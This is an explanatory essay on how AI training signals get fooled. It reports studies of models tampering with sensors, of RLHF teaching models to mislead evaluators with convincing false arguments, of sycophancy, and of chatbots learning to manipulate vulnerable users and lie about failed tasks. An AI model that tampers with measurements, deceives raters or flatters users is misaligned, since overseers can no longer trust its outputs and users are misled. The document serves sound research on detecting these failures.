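An obvious response to tampering is to measure the outcome in several independent ways. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming problems, uses tests hidden from the model, which can expose a program that only stores the expected answers. It also checks whether the model has edited the test files and has a language model judge the solution. Human reviewers look at the results as well.

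Independent sensors can help a great deal. Suppose the SmartVault's search considers 10 plans that protect the diamond and 1,000 that tamper with the sensors. Each tampering plan has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each sensor, independently of the others, and the search keeps only plans for which every sensor indicates that the diamond is safe. With one sensor, the search keeps about 100 tampering plans along with the 10 good ones. With three sensors, it keeps the 10 good plans and about one tampering plan.

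Now suppose that 50 of the tampering plans take over the computer that collects all the readings, and that these always succeed. The expected results are very different:

| Number of sensors | Fakes among surviving plans, if plans must fool each sensor separately | Fakes among surviving plans, if 50 plans control the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 94% |
| 3 | 9% | 84% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 83% |

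Adding sensors eliminates almost all the plans that must fool each sensor separately, but none of the 50 that attack the shared computer. Developers who know about that weakness can give each sensor its own computer, but they would still have to worry about anything else the sensors share, such as a power supply or the person who reads the results.

Extra sensors also make it possible to catch failed attempts at tampering. If an AI fakes the picture from one of two cameras, the pictures will contradict each other. Roger and colleagues base their tampering probe on this, and the many failed attempts METR found suggest that such traces occur in practice. But some kinds of tampering may leave no trace even when they fail. Training can also leave the detector with few examples of tampering to learn from. If developers penalise an AI whenever its measurements disagree, it has an incentive to stop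 making botched attempts, while successful ones still earn full reward. Roger and colleagues suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a separate copy of the model to tamper in a safer environment. They had not tested their detectors against an AI trained to evade them.

Christiano and colleagues favour installing many sensors but give two reasons for not relying on them. First, a sufficiently capable AI with complex plans might defeat any particular set, and nobody can tell in advance whether it could, so this approach falls short of the guarantee they want. Second, continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it would be dangerous and unstable. They would rather remove the incentive to fool the sensors by getting the predictor to report what it represents.

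The first objection also applies to sending a person to look at the diamond. Christiano and colleagues treat a human inspector as another sensor, and in their worst case the SmartVault incapacitates the inspectors and writes their report for them. If a system can only edit files on one computer, a person with a separate copy of the tests is a much better safeguard than the inspectors are in that extreme scenario.

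How much redundant measurements help also depends on the task. The post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, which accompanies the paper, uses a power plant as an example. An AI that runs the plant might buy electricity instead of generating it, or hack the meters, but developers can measure the fuel burned, the current leaving the plant and the company's purchases. A commenter on the post objected that nobody can construct measurements that are both robust and redundant for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. The paper concedes part of this point, saying that if people can recognise good research only once it has led to a complete solution, perfect detection of tampering would not expose an AI that was holding back its best work.

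## Persuasion: changing the rater's judgement

A system can also win approval for a bad outcome through *persuasion*, in which its output changes what the rater concludes from the evidence but leaves that evidence intact and available to her. Suppose the calendar program includes the comment "Every fourth year is a leap year, so this covers the whole range" beside its leap-year check. The reviewer can still read the code, look up the rule about century years and run the program for March 2100. But the comment sounds right and she has other programs to review, so she approves this one.

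Persuasion can be legitimate. If the comment had explained that 2100 is not a leap year and pointed to the line that handles it, it would also have changed her mind, and rightly. A good explanation and a slick one both raise approval, so a developer who looks only at approval can't tell them apart.

### A test for persuasion that tracks the truth

To tell them apart, a developer needs some cases where she knows the right answer. She can then ask whether the explanations raise approval as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Suppose half of all programs work, and compare two styles of explanation:

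| | Working programs approved | Broken programs approved | Share of approved programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Explanations that help the reviewer check | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Explanations that merely sound good | 95% | 55% | 63% |

The last style of explanation raises approval by 15 points for both working and broken programs, which makes the rater's approval slightly worse evidence that a program works. She approves 95 per cent of working programs with either style, so the styles differ only in how many broken programs she approves.

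*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) considers whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. It might, because people may have evolved to scrutinise misleading claims, and true claims may have better arguments behind them. But a good enough search could find "supernormal arguments" that exploit people's sense of what is plausible without staying close to the truth. The paper suggests having a model argue both sides of a claim, a test that works even when nobody can verify the claim. If the model persuades people equally well in either direction, its persuasive power doesn't depend on which side is true.

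*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, with 3,996 Americans over four experiments. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief on a 100-point scale rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these two effects was well within what chance would produce. However, large shifts were more common when the model argued against the theory, which was usually the true side. In that condition 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when the model argued in favour.

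Participants also rated the model, and those ratings resemble training labels more than the changes in belief do. They rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), more informative and less adversarial. A developer who trained on these scores would have rewarded the false side. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants may have preferred the model that argued for conspiracies because they had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against one had to contradict them.

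Much of the model's success in promoting the theories came from false statements. When the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the average rise in belief dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6, while arguing against the theories worked almost as well as before. The share of plainly false claims in the conversations that promoted a theory fell from 23 to 6 per cent. The model could evidently tell many true claims from false ones, but it had to be told to act on this. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start.

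### Wen and colleagues: more approval without more accuracy

The models in those experiments were following instructions to persuade. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary training on human feedback could have the same effect when nobody asks for it. They used two tasks for which they knew the right answers:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
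- In the programming task, a model wrote a solution to a difficult problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge it, and they could write and run their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model against a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled what their evaluators checked. For each task, people then judged outputs for 250 questions from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had written them.

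| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares them on the same questions. The figure in that column rises by 24.1 points for the reading task with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programming.

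The other two columns show that the extra approval went mostly or entirely to wrong outputs, so all three cases fail the test of tracking the truth. If accuracy had stayed exactly level, each extra approval of a wrong output would have raised both approval and the error rate, while each extra approval of a right output would have raised approval and lowered the error rate. For programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 4.8. With the general reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 8.4 points and approvals of right answers by 1.

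The evaluators made an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. They explained some of their mistakes in comments. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The evaluators could check the passage, but they had only three minutes for a text of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words.

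Persuasion explains only part of the programming result. The trained model's wrong programs often exploited a blind spot by passing all of an evaluator's tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. This is closer to persuasion, because the evaluator could see the whole program but could conclude less from it.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers and on the full set of tests. Accuracy went up, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had before. In the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, since training had not rewarded better explanations.

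### The reanalysis

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that much of this effect may have come from faults in the training setup. They had meant to build on the original code but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

The reason was in the code. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story they were about. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether the answer was correct. (The original paper's list of training inputs also leaves out the story, though the paper doesn't discuss the omission.) The model being trained received only the opening of each story, about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones,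 and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of the cut versions as lacking enough information to answer the question. In such cases, a model can do little except guess an answer and argue for it.

They repaired the reading-task setup that used the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced the old language model with a newer one that could take longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in their rerun of the original setup it had fallen slightly as the reward went up.

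To find out which change mattered, they kept the newer model and the other improvements but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, which fits poorly with their summary's claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for it. The change of model, or the reasoning step, must have helped remove the pattern.

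According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues regard the restrictions as part of the design because real evaluators also work with limited information. Wen pointed out that human judges in an earlier study of debate hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids that the reward model lacked, and that a company would treat such restrictions as serious bugs.

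The reanalysis also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward, although that reward model also lacked the story. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not test whether removing these limits would change the result. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that these experiments reveal little about how strongly it acts in a normal setup with paid annotators.

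The human evaluators were hurried but had the passage, and they still approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before. So arguments that the model learned to write for a judge without the passage also worked on people who had it. This is much stronger evidence about judges who cannot check the facts than about judges who can.

The remaining mistakes may still be hard to spot, even when accuracy is higher. At 72 per cent accuracy, 28 per cent of answers are still wrong, and nobody measured how many of them people would approve. Suppose the approval rate for wrong answers rose from 47 to 70 per cent, as it did in the original study with the same reward. Wrong answers that people approve would then fall from about 24 to 20 per cent of all answers. Users would be better off overall, but would find the remaining errors harder to recognise.

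### Confident wording

Some features of an output persuade people without adding any argument. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied one of them by telling language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, marked the errors in each answer. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

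Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without any instruction about tone, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false.

A separate group gave the answers an overall score, which had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. This doesn't show that confidence caused the high scores, since better answers may sound more confident. But in another part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall score far less than a refusal to answer did. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated as equally good. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed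 in other ways too.

The crowdworkers' mistake is systematic, so a reward model can learn it. Tone is also much easier to change than accuracy. For example, a system can delete the word "probably" from an answer even if it cannot work out whether 2100 is a leap year.

### Sycophancy in the labels

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user when it shouldn't. This form of persuasion needs little argument, because the rater already believes what the answer supports. The usual explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and training on their ratings teaches the model to give such answers.

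Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct it. A number β sets how hard training pushes for a high reward r against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It follows that

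new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(βr) over correcting answers)

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20 per cent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives that gap if raters prefer the agreeing answer about 73 per cent of the time. Agreement then rises to 40 per cent at β = 1, 65 per cent at β = 2 and 83 per cent at β = 3. Training thus turns a moderate preference among raters into a strong tendency to agree in the model. If the starting model never agrees, agreement stays at zero.

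The result depends on how strong the raters' preferences are as well as how common they are. Under weak optimisation, it depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is outrageous. The average log-odds is then slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09), so correcting answers get a higher reward on average even though raters choose agreeing answers more often.

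Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on 64 answers per prompt that agreed with a false claim and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers sampled more answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

The preferences of actual people are more mixed than the usual explanation implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far answers in three datasets validated the user's claim, and whether the claim deserved it. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena records votes from real users, and Community Alignment has annotators from five countries. The figures below are the chance that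 the preferred answer was the more validating of the two, minus the chance that it was the less validating:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Preferring validation is not a fault when the claim is valid. Chatbot Arena was the only dataset in which people favoured validation more for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, since they may believe the mistake in it. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't test the conjecture properly.

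Labels that reward agreement for good reasons may still teach a model the wrong rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. On such data, "agree when the user is right" and "agree" fit the labels equally well.

Raters' judgements cannot explain all sycophancy, however. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from before and after the later stages of training. It measured how far a suggested answer, placed before a multiple-choice question, shifted the model's probabilities. Every base model, trained only to predict text, already shifted towards the suggestion, and shifted further when the suggestion was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable person. Dropping a stated answer when the user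 objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. Some of those versions had been trained on example answers but had not yet had any preference training, so preference labels cannot be the only cause.

### Training on users' approval

Paid raters usually judge conversations they have no stake in. But when a developer trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the person the output persuades also labels it.

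On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It began to withdraw it three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

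The trial couldn't have exposed the problem, because it measured the same thing as the new reward signal. If users like being flattered, they will favor a flattering model in a trial just as they did in the training data. OpenAI's account is an early assessment of an update that combined several changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that effect under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. They took a small chatbot that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on the simulated users' ratings. When these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their drug use, violence or theft, it learned to do so within a few rounds. On political questions, it came to agree strongly with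 even the most extreme views.

In a further experiment, most users of a therapy chatbot gave sensible feedback and a few rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when those few were 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and give harmful encouragement only to them. At that rate, a developer who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13 per cent chance of missing these users entirely. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety data to the training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings, but filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

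These users were simulated, and the researchers designed their feedback to be exploitable, but real people share some of the tendency. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

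Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They used a classifier to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by agreeing that people were persecuting her or by writing her private messages for her. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, and did the same for conversations in which they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort beliefs.

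Developers don't have to train a model directly on such ratings. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard Anthropic preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite harmful influence, the share of harmful answers changed little. The preference model favoured harmful answers less than the users' ratings did, but it didn't reliably discourage them.

### When the rater's standards change

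In most of these cases, the rater ends up with a false belief, which someone who knows the facts can correct. The case is harder when she ends up wanting something different.

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a simulated assistant tried to book a ticket for a user and got an error. Sometimes it lied about the result, which she couldn't see, but it also learned to ask whether she was sure she wanted to visit New York in such weather. Suppose the forecast is accurate and she decides to stay at home. The assistant has failed by her original standard, but she now thinks she has avoided a bad trip and gives it a thumbs-up. She need not be mistaken about any fact, but her standard for a good outcome has changed.

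*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides a formal model of such cases. Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function, which scores each step from a state s through an action a to a new state s′. The paper instead uses a family of reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ stands for the person's current standards and the AI's actions can change θ. The same step may score well under one value of θ and badly under another. The paper compares eight natural definitions of what an aligned AI should do in this situation. Each either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

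If developers score an assistant by the user's final standards, they reward it for making the user easier to please, but if they use the user's initial standards, they penalise good teaching. For example, a novice writer may admire ornate prose at first and come to prefer plain sentences after a month with a good editor. His writing has got worse by his old standards. Requiring approval by both his old and new standards would protect users from a manipulative assistant, but it would also rule out the editor. Developers can't solve this by forbidding the assistant to affect anyone's standards, because it could then discuss little that matters.

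Regret offers some evidence about which changes people would reject. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent personal messages written by Claude and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this received far fewer thumbs-up than average. But regret can affect a rating only if the user feels it before she rates the conversation. Someone whose standards have changed permanently will feel no regret, whether a wise editor or a flatterer changed them.

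It can also be hard to tell whether a person's standards have changed or only her beliefs. Sharma and colleagues cite the experiments on sycophantic advice as showing that people became less willing to repair a conflict after talking to a sycophantic model. They may have come to believe, perhaps falsely, that the other person was to blame, or they may have come to care less about making peace. Either change could lead to the same thumbs-up, so we couldn't tell from the rating which had occurred.

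If "good" means good by the user's own standards, the reality concept is incomplete until someone decides which of her standards count. That can't be determined from her labels, because each one reflects only the standards she held when she gave it.

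## Work that raters cannot inspect

The calendar reviewer missed a fault that she could have found. Suppose she now receives a program that schedules engine maintenance for an airline. She can see all the code, nobody has doctored the test results, and no comment urges her to approve. She still can't judge the program, because she doesn't know how engine parts wear out. A rater cannot inspect work when she lacks the knowledge or time to judge it, even with all the existing evidence in front of her.

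### Difficulty, length, volume and delay

Some work is too difficult for a rater to check however long she looks at it, and even its author may struggle to check it. The mathematician Peter Scholze finished a proof with so many interacting parts that he was not certain it was right (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

A rater who could follow any single page of a long work may still be unable to check all of it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates the work needed to write out a 166-page paper by OpenAI in enough detail for a computer to check it. It assumes 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times that for a research page, which comes to 132,800 hours, or more than 70 years of work for one person. A human referee reads much faster, but only by taking many steps on trust.

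Even when raters can check each item, there may be too many to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts. If a referee needed 40 hours for each, reading them all would take about 16 working years. Spot checks don't help much when errors are rare: if three of the 722 were faulty, a random check of 50 would have about an 81 per cent chance of missing all three. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes the same trade-off between depth and coverage in the grading of automated research. One team had a paper's original authors judge an AI's attempt at the same question. They had spent months on the subject, but they covered only five runs and two papers.

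Adding raters or giving them more time can help when there is too much work to inspect or each piece is too long. It doesn't help when the consequences arrive after the label is due, because nobody has the evidence yet. Researchers then look for a substitute that is available sooner. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure whether models can pick good research projects, uses the rate at which a paper collects citations, but says this proxy is probably flawed.

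### What the labels then contain

A rater who cannot judge a case can guess, abstain or go by some sign that she is able to read.

If a rater guesses at random on the hard cases, half her labels there will be wrong, and nothing about a case predicts whether its label is wrong. Those labels then favour neither the reality concept nor the appearance concept, and mostly teach a model that her verdicts on such cases are random.

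If a rater abstains because she cannot inspect the work, developers drop the case. Only easy examples remain, and on those the reality concept and the appearance concept agree, as they do when raters make no mistakes. Researchers can train a model on easy cases and test it on hard ones whose answers they know, but they cannot predict the result from her labels alone.

Judging by a proxy can do more harm. Suppose the reviewer cannot tell which of 200 programs work, and half of them do. Of the 100 with tidy code and good documentation, 60 work, and 40 of the other 100 do. She approves the tidy ones and rejects the rest, which is sensible given what she knows, and she is right about 120 of the 200. A system that tracks tidiness matches all 200 of her labels, while one that tracks whether programs work matches only 120. If developers then train a program-writer to win her approval, it will learn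 to make everything tidy. Her approval rate will rise from 50 to 100 per cent, but half the programs will still fail, assuming that tidiness doesn't itself make programs work.

This is a learnable mistake, but a second careful look would not correct it, since she was already using the best evidence she could read. Developers can remove some proxies, for example by hiding the author's name so that the rater cannot go by reputation, but style is harder to remove. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by six language models with papers that human researchers went on to publish. Experts who did not know which were which found the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A rater who could judge only the presentation would therefore have missed most of the difference. Models used as judges have their own proxies, and *DesignTaste*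 (2026) cites evidence that they are biased by the length and order of answers.

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are hard to judge, and their results come late. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well people and models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals from human-written pitches for four-month projects. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes per proposal for scoring and four for discussion. The labels record what the researchers thought of the plans and don't depend on how any project turned out.

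Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two who had been in the other discussion pair. For two proposals that answered the same question, they agreed this often:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance agreement would be 50 per cent. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and judgements were clearly better than chance only when researchers still held them with strong confidence afterwards, as they did in 65 of the 353 comparisons. Agreement rose to 83 per cent among pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

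To get enough pairs for a benchmark, the team also compared proposals written for different questions. The benchmark has 92 pairs, and each label is one confident researcher's preference. Other researchers' scores agree with the labels an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Keeping only confident preferences makes sense for a test, which needs clear answers. But a developer who filtered training labels this way would keep mainly the proposals that experts find easy to rank, and the system would then have to judge the harder ones.

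The best model in the August 2026 study, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time. Most of the others scored within the range expected by chance, and with so few pairs each figure could be off by about 10 points. The models also relied on a proxy, which was how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. Their instructions told them not to dwell on this, but judging by the reasons they gave, it drove 42 per cent of their verdicts on pairs that shared a question. When the team hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

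### What expert agreement can establish

Baig and colleagues explain that they have to use human judgement as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify. Experts agree 77 per cent of the time, so this ground truth may be unreliable.

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better. Whenever two experts disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. They disagree on 23 per cent of pairs, so between them they average at least 11.5 per cent wrong, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 88.5 per cent. Agreement sets no useful lower limit, because two experts who make the same mistake also agree. If their mistakes were independent, and each expert were right with probability p, then

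P(they agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

and 77 per cent agreement would mean that each is right about 87 per cent of the time. The 53 per cent agreement of the first, unfiltered scores would mean 62 per cent. But experts in one field read the same papers and share many expectations, so their mistakes are probably not independent, and the true figures could be lower.

The recorded discussions help explain the errors. Baig and colleagues traced 28 per cent of the disagreements to misreadings, confusing text or doubts about how far a proposal answered its question, and another 9 per cent to a researcher not knowing about relevant earlier work. Careful reading and better preparation could fix most of these. In 23 per cent of cases, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. One of them may well be right, but only the experiment would show which.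 In a further 21 per cent, they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, and there may be no fact about which proposal is better until somebody decides how much each criterion counts.

A perfect judge would match the labels only as often as the labels are right. If the experts shared enough mistakes that only 70 per cent of the labels were right, a perfect judge would score 70, which is lower than the experts score against one another. Training a model to score above 70 would make its judgement worse. Shared mistakes are unlikely to be why current models score near 50, since swapping the order of two proposals could move the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. They would matter more for a model that judged better than the experts.

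*TIGER* (2026) shows how far the learned standard depends on who supplied the labels. It trained reward models on ratings of research ideas by two PhD researchers and three AI models. The reward models trained on the PhD researchers' ratings predicted the same researcher's choices 77 and 80 per cent of the time, and the other researcher's choices 75 per cent of the time in both cases. Those trained on the AI ratings matched the PhDs' choices only 46 to 67 per cent of the time. Yet a reward model trained on the ratings of either Gemini 3.7 or Haiku, two of the AI raters, predicted the other's choices about 91 per cent of the time. Using agreement as a measure of accuracy would therefore have favoured these two AI raters over the PhDs.

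One part of research judgement does have a measurable result. *TasteVal* (2026) gives a model or a person a fixed research problem and records how much computing they need to reach a given score. Reaching it with half the computing an expert needs counts as having twice the expert's experimental taste. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did 2.3 times as well as the best human attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. This figure doesn't depend on raters' opinions of the experiments, so a model can get full credit for an experiment that experts would have advised against. The test leaves out the choice of problem, which is a large part of what the researchers in TASTE had to judge.

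### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger check. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to test every step. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using it to verify his own research papers. A correct verdict from Lean labels a proof's validity without depending on anyone's stamina or expertise, so difficulty and length matter far less. Scholze turned to Lean because he had doubts about his proof, and Lean confirmed it. OpenAI verified the 166-page paper in 17 hours.

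About 45 per cent of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October came with Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, partly to repair proofs. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

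*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog, points out that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. On its own, this is weak evidence that checked papers are safer, because more than half of the papers had no code and the three withdrawals go back to a single error. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through, but this is a far smaller risk than a tired referee missing an error.

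Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches the intended theorem. The blog post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The code looks right to a casual reader, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but they would not notice a mistake that made a statement too easy to prove.

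A proof can also be valid and cover less than the paper does. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The main result announced in one paper is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises more formal proofs as they become available. The formal proof for the company's December papers on four-dimensional spheres also covers less than the papers do. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem, which gives a single counterexample, enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many such spheres.

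Raters may be unable to check even the statement that a formal proof establishes. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that give the statement its meaning take up about 5,600 lines of code, which is far less to check than the more than 250,000 lines that the statement's file draws on. But the blog post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

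For training, a lot depends on who writes the statement to be proved. If people fix it in advance and get it right, "Lean accepts the proof" and "the theorem is proved" are equivalent. If the system writes its own statements, it can earn the label by proving something easier than its developers wanted, and they must inspect the statement to notice. Acceptance also doesn't show whether a piece of formal mathematics is worth having, because Lean could accept every proof in a careless project as well as in a careful one. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

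### Which outcomes have a check

Most valued outcomes have a weaker check than a proof does, and the check often covers only part of what people want:

| Outcome | Rater-independent check | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A proof is valid | a proof checker | whether the statement is the intended one |
| A program gives the right output | running it where the answer is known | inputs nobody tried |
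| Experiments on a fixed problem are efficient | score reached for the computing used | whether the problem is worth solving |
| A research direction is promising | later results, after the label is due | nearly everything at the time of choosing |
| A policy is sound | later measurements of some effects | what would have happened otherwise, and which effects matter |
| Strategic advice is wise | usually none | nearly everything |

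A model that does well on tasks raters can check may not do well on tasks they can't. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, although two of them top its general index of AI capabilities.

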